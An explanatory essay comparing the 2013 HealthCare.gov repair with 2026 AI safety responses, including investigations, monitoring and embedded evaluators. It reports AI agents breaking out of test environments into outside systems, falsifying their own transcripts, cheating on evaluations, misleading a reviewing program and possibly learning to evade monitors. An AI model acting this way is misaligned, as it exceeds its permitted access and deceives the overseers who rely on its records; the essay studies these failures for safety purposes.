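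Some reversals are normal when a new administration moves fast, and defenders regard DOGE as a necessary shock to a bloated bureaucracy. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, told a House hearing in June 2026 that DOGE had made "really important strides", according to FedScoop's *No plans for a DOGE after-action report, Russell Vought says*. He said Congress had adopted many of its reductions in the ordinary budget. Savings that Congress enacted would be real even if DOGE's list of savings was wrong. But Vought said there would be no closing report, so the administration has offered no full account that others could check.

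Critics argue that the teams cut first and learned afterwards. Senators Gary Peters and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, called the effort "slapdash and deceptive" in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*. At the June hearing, Democrats pointed out that HHS planned to hire 12,000 people after cutting nearly 21,000. The critics are mostly the administration's political opponents, but WTOP News' *The true impact of the Trump administration's efforts* (2026) reports that several agencies themselves acknowledged having cut too far and tried to restore staff in critical areas.

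Strong White House backing got DOGE's teams into agency systems within days, but they still did not know which contracts, buildings and employees an agency could do without. The people who did know were mostly insiders, and many of them had reason to fear for their jobs, whereas HealthCare.gov's engineers had welcomed the help. It is hard to separate the effect of DOGE's authority from that of its purpose, because a team sent to cut an agency would have trouble winning cooperation under any rules. Results on the 2013 team's dashboard were also harder to exaggerate than the savings on the list DOGE compiled itself.

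### What remained in late 2026

The temporary organization ended on schedule on 4 July 2026, but the US DOGE Service continued because Trump's order had set no end date for it, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Of the 206 DOGE staff whom GAO identified in the Executive Office of the President, at least 128 had left by the end of January 2026. In April a director of the service stationed at CMS told FedScoop that it had 90-some employees across many agencies and was growing. The White House requested $35 million for it in the 2027 budget. By then, according to WTOP News, its work had moved back toward government technology and services to the public, which is roughly what the Digital Service had done. So far there is little public evidence of how well it does this work.

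Meanwhile the government had lost many of its own technologists. The Trump administration closed 18F, the other federal technology office of the Obama years. More than 16,500 people in computing jobs had left the government since Trump took office, according to official figures in FedScoop's June 2026 story *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*.

The US Tech Force is the main attempt to replace them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched it in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. OPM director Scott Kupor said it would place engineers inside agencies instead of gathering them in a single office, according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*. By June 2026, 37 companies had signed up as partners,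 according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. They agreed to provide training and nominate employees for temporary government service.

Kupor expected the first offers within 30 to 45 days. Hiring took longer than that suggests:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Just over 700 vetted candidates; some offers made, but Kupor was not certain that anyone had started |
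| May 2026 | About 200 hires, of whom around 10 had started |
| November 2026 | About 500 engineers, half the goal |

The April figures come from FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* and the last from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), in which Kupor said that the program "is going really well." Five hundred recruits in 11 months is respectable for federal hiring, but it is about 3 percent of the number of people who had left computing jobs by June, and most of the recruits are early in their careers. Their two-year terms at least give them more time to learn the systems they work on than a visitor has in a few weeks.

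The Pentagon started its own recruitment drive within the program in June (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). The US Digital Corps, a separate fellowship, graduated its largest class in July (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). These programs may give agencies more people who can spot a failing project early. But they recruit for ordinary jobs, and a reserve corps for AI emergencies would need to recruit at closer to the speed Park did by telephone in 2013.

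## Emergency teams for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the UK government announced an early emergency team for AI safety, a taskforce with £100 million modeled on the group that had secured the country's Covid-19 vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and recruited researchers from universities and industry. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and made it a permanent body in November, now called the AI Security Institute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised early access to their models, but the taskforce could not compel them to provide it. No particular model had failed, so the taskforce was preparing for future dangers. In 2026, by contrast, outsiders went into AI companies after something had gone wrong.

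### Three investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. It began its own inquiry and on 29 July agreed to let outsiders investigate as well. They started work at its offices that evening.

The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days on site over three visits and published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after they began. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

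| What the team had | What it did not have |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning (transcripts) | The model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| 1.2 million entries from the hidden message board the agents used | Direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A view of OpenAI's own report before publication |
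| About $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models | The right to publish non-public information without OpenAI's consent |

The team could not order changes. It had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether the test had encouraged them. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, and how training had produced the behavior. METR thinks a full independent investigation should cover such causes and acknowledges this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

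OpenAI's own staff therefore handled the repairs. According to Fortune (2026), the company brought in monitoring tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If nobody resolves the alert in that time, the tools pause the activity automatically.

### How the investigators got better data

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the team about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and then the complete message board late on the last day. The team wrote in its draft that it could not draw confident conclusions from this material, and OpenAI invited the team back.

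On the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board, found 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that wrote them, but could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then collected almost 1,200 transcripts with a simple search similar to one the team had proposed. On the third visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the agent behind six more.

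The extra data changed the findings, because the team learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such falsifications. The ones the team found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. In a two-day investigation, the team would have missed this and treated the transcripts as more reliable than they were.

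The investigators had no formal power over OpenAI, but they could publish the limits of their evidence, which gave the company a reason to remove those limits. OpenAI still decided whether to do so. The team had asked for broader data on 3 August, but the company chose to go ahead without it because gathering it would take too long.

The team also had more evidence than it could read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to about a billion words. Three people reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need nearly four years to finish them. The team therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and OpenAI raised the speed limit on its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

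GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran the other 5 percent or so of the attacking agents, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no specific case of the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

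METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access. It acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgment in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so readers can only partly check the findings.

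### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found similar failures when it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An outside organization's test environment had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's response and a large staff reassignment that had begun before the incidents.

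The reassignment and the pauses had different causes, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers them in one story, so readers could easily take both for reactions to the events of July.

| Period in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| From early April | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features | More capable models and wider use of agents were increasing its exposure faster than its defenses |
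| April, for about a month | Froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could check them |
| After the July incidents | Paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks the riskier training environments | Needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen isolation |

The April effort reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, retired old infrastructure and isolated running programs better. Some researchers also took part, and Anthropic credits these results to the effort as a whole, so it is unclear how much the 150 engineers contributed.

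Product engineers know a company's systems but may have to learn security work. Anthropic gave them from April until early summer and paused new features, which freed them from competing work, much as Brooks recommended reducing the scope of a late project. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer, though Anthropic both set the criteria and judged whether teams had met them.

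The effort had overlooked tests run by other organizations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest incident took place in April, the month the reassignment began, and went unnoticed for about three months, according to the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Casar wrote to the company that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to them, because the fault lay in another organization's environment. That is a fair defense of the engineers' work, but it also means the company had put its extra staff on a different problem from the one that surfaced in July.

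The freeze on training environments dealt more directly with the models' behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. If a task is impossible or easy to cheat on, the model may learn to cheat. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of its environments and reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier automated warnings as false alarms.

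The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of the faulty environments to see what effect they could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports the claim that careless training can cause such behavior. It is weaker evidence that the freeze prevented worse incidents, because the experimental model was trained on a concentrated set of bad tasks, which ordinary training would have mixed with many others.

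By the end of August Anthropic had resumed its cyber tests and most of its training. A new classifier, a program that screens the model's actions, could block an escape attempt before it ran, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic later wrote in its assessment of the incidents that pre-release testing had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but said that finding the most worrying behavior in advance "remains challenging."

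### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving independent evaluators a place inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same, with "employee-like access." Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case. Outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but a model can do damage earlier, during training or internal use. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. And a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Apollo is an evaluator itself and would gain work from the change,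 but the Hugging Face attack, which agents carried out during internal testing, supports its first point.

Anthropic moved first. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members received company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about model design because evaluators may also work for competitors. Even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

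Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. In August, by contrast, OpenAI could remove any non-public information. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its program on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. It had signed agreements with four organizations, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

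| Evaluator at OpenAI | Assignment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a stress test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed access |
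| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

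Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others, and access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee tells the team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. That right gives Apollo the kind of leverage METR had in August, but an evaluator can report only the gaps it knows about. Colleagues' unguarded messages are one way to learn of others.

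Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called all four credible choices but thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. He also argued that the program plausibly met the White House Accord but fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right given the terms OpenAI announced, since an ordinary employee does not need permission to speak to a colleague.

Anthropic's wider access has drawn a different criticism. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Krell said those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and he expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with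 the documents.

Neither program had been running long by December. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would end no earlier than mid-March 2027, and Transluce's six weeks no earlier than late December. The evaluators inspect and report, but the companies decide whether to pause a training run or repair a safeguard.

### How quickly Washington could hire

All these teams entered at a company's invitation. If a government wanted to send its own experts, it would first have to hire them. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) found that most of the relevant expertise was outside the US government, in AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely took three to six months.

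| Hiring route | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | Appointees may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No way to share the cost of a salary |

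If an agency had started hiring on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the attack, its first recruits would have arrived between late October and late January. METR's team had published by the end of August.

Security clearances can add to the delay. LawAI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months and the highest levels take six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get the clearances such work will often require, which excludes many AI experts in the country. Rules on past drug use may exclude or deter others.

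Conflicts of interest are hardest to resolve for the people who know the most. Employees of AI companies often hold shares or stock options whose value could depend on the government's decisions in a crisis. Federal rules are meant to stop officials from profiting in this way, but few people would sell their holdings for a few weeks of public service, and restrictions on their later work could last much longer than the job. Employers may also refuse to release staff, since a crisis would make them more valuable to the company.

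LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods as Special Government Employees, a status for temporary service. They would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI suggests the corps could be housed in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology. LawAI considers the corps the only one of its six recommendations that might meet the need by itself.

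A corps would allow the slow steps to be completed before an emergency, when delay does little harm. It would not remove conflicts of interest over shares. The best-qualified reservist for a fault in one company's model might also work for that company or its closest rival. Job protection would not help much if an employer and the government needed the same few specialists in the same week.

LawAI also proposes a cheaper option of using contracts to keep experts on retainer for immediate use. The White House improvised something similar in 2013 when the outside engineers joined QSSI's payroll. Contracts arranged beforehand would avoid some hiring obstacles, but LawAI doubts they could fill every gap.

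The government's next hiring program, the US Tech Force, did not fill this gap. It recruits for two-year jobs, while LawAI wants specialists available within days or weeks. After the July incidents, the White House Accord left it to companies to bring in outside evaluators. Members of Congress, including Casar, questioned the developers by letter.

In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court may be able to order the company to change its practices, which none of the outside teams could do, but a contested lawsuit can take years.

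## Which features of the rescue carry over to an urgent AI safety effort

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of the HealthCare.gov rescue with AI safety work. A technology columnist in Newsday came closest when he warned that DOGE had driven technologists out of government and left it unprepared for a crisis, particularly one involving AI. He was concerned about the loss of talented staff, not whether the methods of 2013 would work on an AI system. For each feature of the repair, the comparison below covers what it did, what it depends on, and whether people trying to fix a dangerous fault in an AI system within weeks or months would have it.

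### People and authority

In 2013, the engineers' requests carried weight because the White House backed them. Such backing works only if one person has power over everyone whose work the repair affects. The head of an AI company has more of that power than Zients had, because the company owns the code and employs the staff, while Zients had to act through CMS and its contracts. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and announced safeguards that it said "required substantial engineering work", Fortune (2026) reported.

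That power does not extend to other organizations' systems. After the incidents in an outside partner's test environment, Anthropic had to ask every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices, such as checking before each test that the environment is sealed. The incentives also differ. Every repair brought the White House closer to the working website it wanted, whereas a safety repair at an AI company may delay a product the company wants to sell. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, found it hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if OpenAI had paused its training as a publicly traded company.

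The rescue also needed insiders who knew the code and were willing to open their work to strangers. AI companies have such people. During its month-long freeze on changes to training environments, Anthropic asked the staff who owned each environment to test and repair it. But nobody writes the numbers inside a trained model by hand, so insiders can know every step of the training and still not know why the model behaves as it does. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic searched its training data for the source of what it called biased reasoning, where a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and found no single root cause.

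A single list of priorities helped at HealthCare.gov because the engineers could rank faults by how many applicants each one stopped. A safety team can rank known faults similarly. OpenAI kept many workloads paused until they met stricter security rules, and moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. Ranking is harder when the worst fault may almost never appear. An AI agent that attacked a hospital once in a million tasks might belong at the top of a safety team's list, even though an error that stopped one applicant in a million would have been at the bottom of Dickerson's.

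Half a dozen newcomers could help in 2013 because their tools worked on any large website. Security engineers could likewise help at an AI company, since isolating a network is similar work everywhere. People who know how to read agents' transcripts can also start quickly, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. As with a reserve corps, though, the people best prepared to help one company will often work for a competitor, since the leading developers employ hundreds of such specialists, according to LawAI. Google did not compete with HealthCare.gov, so it had no comparable reason to keep Dickerson from helping.

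### Measurement and repair

Before the ad hoc team installed monitoring, HealthCare.gov staff often learned about outages from CNN, according to a team member quoted by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Monitoring helped because it covered the whole site and the people watching it could act on what they saw. AI companies already monitor their agents and are expanding that work. OpenAI said publicly that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, Heath reports.

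OpenAI had some monitoring before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from a closed test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The test continued, and the attack followed in July. CMS had also received accurate warnings before launching HealthCare.gov and did too little about them. An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the work and is expected to do so.

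The repair team could also test a fix quickly. Caching shortened page load times on the evening the team introduced it. Such quick tests require a fault that shows up within minutes and a change that engineers can undo. Changes to the software around a model often meet both conditions. For example, engineers who block a cluster's outgoing traffic can check the block by trying to send some. Retraining a model takes longer, but a developer can undo that too. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier saved copy.

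Caching was also a known remedy that the engineers had seen work on other sites. Sealing a test environment and removing unneeded access to model weights are standard remedies too. There is no equally reliable remedy for a model that will cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, but it hasn't eliminated the behavior.

Smith and his colleagues could put an untested ID patch on the live site because the site was already down. A company can take the same risk with a system it has switched off. A hasty fix to training carries a risk that a patch to HealthCare.gov did not, because it could teach the model to hide the fault. When Anthropic built live monitors for its training environments, it had to adapt them so that training would not encourage the model to evade them. It had also discovered that some training runs had mistakenly rewarded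 or penalized the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Developers try to avoid this because the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

The public deadline of 30 November gave everyone a common goal, and it worked best for repairs whose completion people could check. Officials defined success only after they knew the result, though. The exit criteria in Anthropic's 2026 security work required each team to meet a standard before returning, rather than setting a date. If a company promised to finish judging a model's safety by a certain day, the promise would mostly pressure its staff to approve the model, much as the 1 October launch date did at CMS.

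### Where the method fits best

Much of the urgent safety work of 2026 was engineering with a visible result. Engineers can check whether a test environment lets traffic out to the internet. A training task is faulty if nobody can solve it honestly, and a person can usually find out by trying. During Anthropic's freeze, its staff rewrote the rules for every environment and rebuilt the review process, and each repaired environment had to pass review again before anyone could use it in training. Problems like these have known fixes and quick tests, and many engineers already have the skills to solve them.

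The closest parallel to 2013 is that the AI companies, like CMS, already owned much of what they needed. CMS had New Relic licenses before the outsiders arrived. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. Anthropic likewise found that the screening programs it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. It had deliberately turned such safeguards off because they interfere with measuring what a model can do. Both companies were judging their own safeguards against attacks they already understood, so the safeguards may work less well against a new kind of attack. Still, an outsider who had asked why the tests ran without safeguards might have prevented a good deal of harm using tools the companies already had.

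### AI agents as added hands

An AI safety effort might also have a kind of labor that Zients could not buy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could repair the behavior of other models. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. For each failure, they set five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to improve a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. Each agent repeated the same steps for up to 48 hours:

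1. It read a survey of earlier research, which other agents had compiled, and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It proposed a method and described it in a short paper, before there were any results.
3. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
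5. A separate program scored the model, and the result went onto a shared forum.

The best methods reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only about 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, a measure Anthropic calls the "percentage of safety gap closed".

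Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The costs are easier to compare. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 at the study's figure of about $4 an hour each, not counting the graphics processors. One researcher working the full eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

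This changes Brooks's arithmetic. In the earlier equation, *T*(*n*) = *W*/*n* + *a* + *c*(*n* − 1)/2, more people divide the work *W*, but the last term, for coordination, grows with the team. The agents still need the training time *a*, but no veteran has to stop work to provide it, because they all read the same survey. They also read one ranked board and do not talk in pairs. If reading the board takes each agent a fixed time *b*, the formula becomes

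*T*(*n*) = *W*/*n* + *a* + *b*.

The time now keeps falling as the team grows. With the invented values from earlier (100 for *W*, 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *c*), forty people need a little over 13 weeks. If *b* is 1, forty agents need 4.5 weeks. Sharing results still seems to matter. When the researchers removed the forum in a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, although a single run is weak evidence.

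The new formula leaves out the time people spend checking results. In the study, benchmarks scored each method automatically. If each agent instead produces *m* results, a person needs a time *h* to judge each one, and there are *R* reviewers, checking adds *hmn*/*R*, which grows with the number of agents. If each of the forty agents produced five results, and each result took one of two reviewers half a day, checking would take 10 weeks and the whole job 14.5, longer than forty people would have needed. The agents in the study proposed 1,601 methods, which would take one person 40 working weeks to judge at one hour each.

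Some of the agents' work also had to be checked for cheating, which the researchers found in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Most often an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewing program about a forbidden step. None of these methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

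An early test came closer to a real emergency. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tried over 50 ways of reducing the ten failures together. The best brought the model to 65 percent on Petri, which tests a model's behavior in simulated conversations. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 percent. Such speed would be very valuable in a crisis if the fault were one of those ten, or something else people already knew how to measure, because the agents needed a benchmark to improve the model.

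### Faults that a dashboard cannot show

Everyone working on HealthCare.gov could agree on what counted as a failed page, but METR (2026) had no such agreement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and its estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

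| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few disputed attempts can change the result considerably. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the test to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

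The sources on HealthCare.gov also disagree, for instance about whether the repaired site could hold 35,000 or 50,000 people at once. Those figures differ by less than half, and either would have been a great improvement on October. METR's highest estimate of the model's time horizon is about 24 times its lowest. A repair team relying on such a measurement could not have known whether the previous day's change had made any difference. The time horizon measures ability, not safety, but a safety test has the same weakness if the model can cheat on it. METR had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

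Misbehavior is also harder to interpret than the error rate at the XOC, where a drop was good news. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported them, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to evade detection.

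One objection is that this reasoning treats both good and bad results as grounds for worry, so no result could be reassuring. METR answers that outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to see whether training has removed a fault or taught the model to hide it. The evaluators who moved into Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn may get some of that access, but inspecting those systems is much slower than looking at a screen.

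Even faults that have already occurred can be hard to count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The ad hoc team, by contrast, could see the site's error rate within moments of connecting New Relic.

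Even if a team finds a dangerous tendency, it may not know how to remove it. According to Reed's summary of an interview, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks the major companies have plausible alignment plans but little evidence that these will work on systems far more capable than today's. His institute tests AI models, so he is well placed to know, though he is describing future systems and not the faults in 2026 systems.

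### One repair and one judgment

Suppose a software update stops an AI company's monitor from covering a third of what its agents do, and the company has two weeks to restore full coverage. Suppose also that another team has two weeks to judge whether a new model is safe to release. The features of the 2013 rescue apply very differently to these two tasks.

| Feature | Restoring the monitor | Judging the release |
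|---|---|---|
| Backing from the top | The chief executive can pause the unmonitored agents | The chief executive can delay the release but wants to sell the model |
| Willing insiders | The monitor's programmers can explain how it works | Staff know how they trained the model, but not everything it learned |
| One list of priorities | Gaps, ranked by what the agents could damage | Only the faults that somebody already suspects |
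| Few newcomers | Engineers from other companies know similar systems | Evaluators know the methods but need long access |
| Shared monitoring | Share of actions screened, share of alerts answered | No agreed measure |
| Fast test of each fix | Planted attacks, within minutes | Some faults appear only in work lasting days |
| Known remedy | Go back to the previous version | Restrict or withhold the model |
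| Untested fixes | Acceptable while the agents are paused | Dangerous, because they may hide the fault |
| Public deadline | Useful | Harmful if the model goes out by default |

The engineers would first pause the agents that the monitor cannot see. The HealthCare.gov team had no equivalent step, because closing the site was the harm they were trying to end. The engineers could then install the monitor's earlier version on a few servers, as the ad hoc team did with New Relic, and replay records of past attacks to see whether the monitor stops them. If it catches all *n* attacks, the engineers can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 3/*n* of such attacks, or 1 percent if *n* is 300.

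That limit applies only to attacks like the planted ones. The team should also test each type of monitor separately. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in its incidents, but that a monitor which read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that its environment was simulated. The team would also have to make sure that someone answers the alerts, and add an automatic pause, like the one Fortune reported at OpenAI, in case nobody does. With these steps, a small team could plausibly finish within the two weeks.

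The team judging the release has a harder problem with numbers. Anthropic's first search found three incidents involving six test runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 similar runs would have only about a 4 percent chance of showing even one such attack. Yet when Anthropic later recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The behavior was rare across all the tests but common in that situation, which Anthropic had never tested before release. Thinking to test it would have helped much more than running the old tests more times.

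The team also has to combine its evidence into a single judgment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a safety effort may fail at this step even if everyone involved, including the AI agents, is honest. They call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear standard of success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Different tests often share assumptions, so they can all be wrong for the same reason.

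Suppose five tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault (an invented figure). If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. But if half of each test's misses come from one shared blind spot, all five will miss the fault about 10 percent of the time, over 300 times as often. An assessment that assumed the tests were independent would therefore look very convincing but be wrong.

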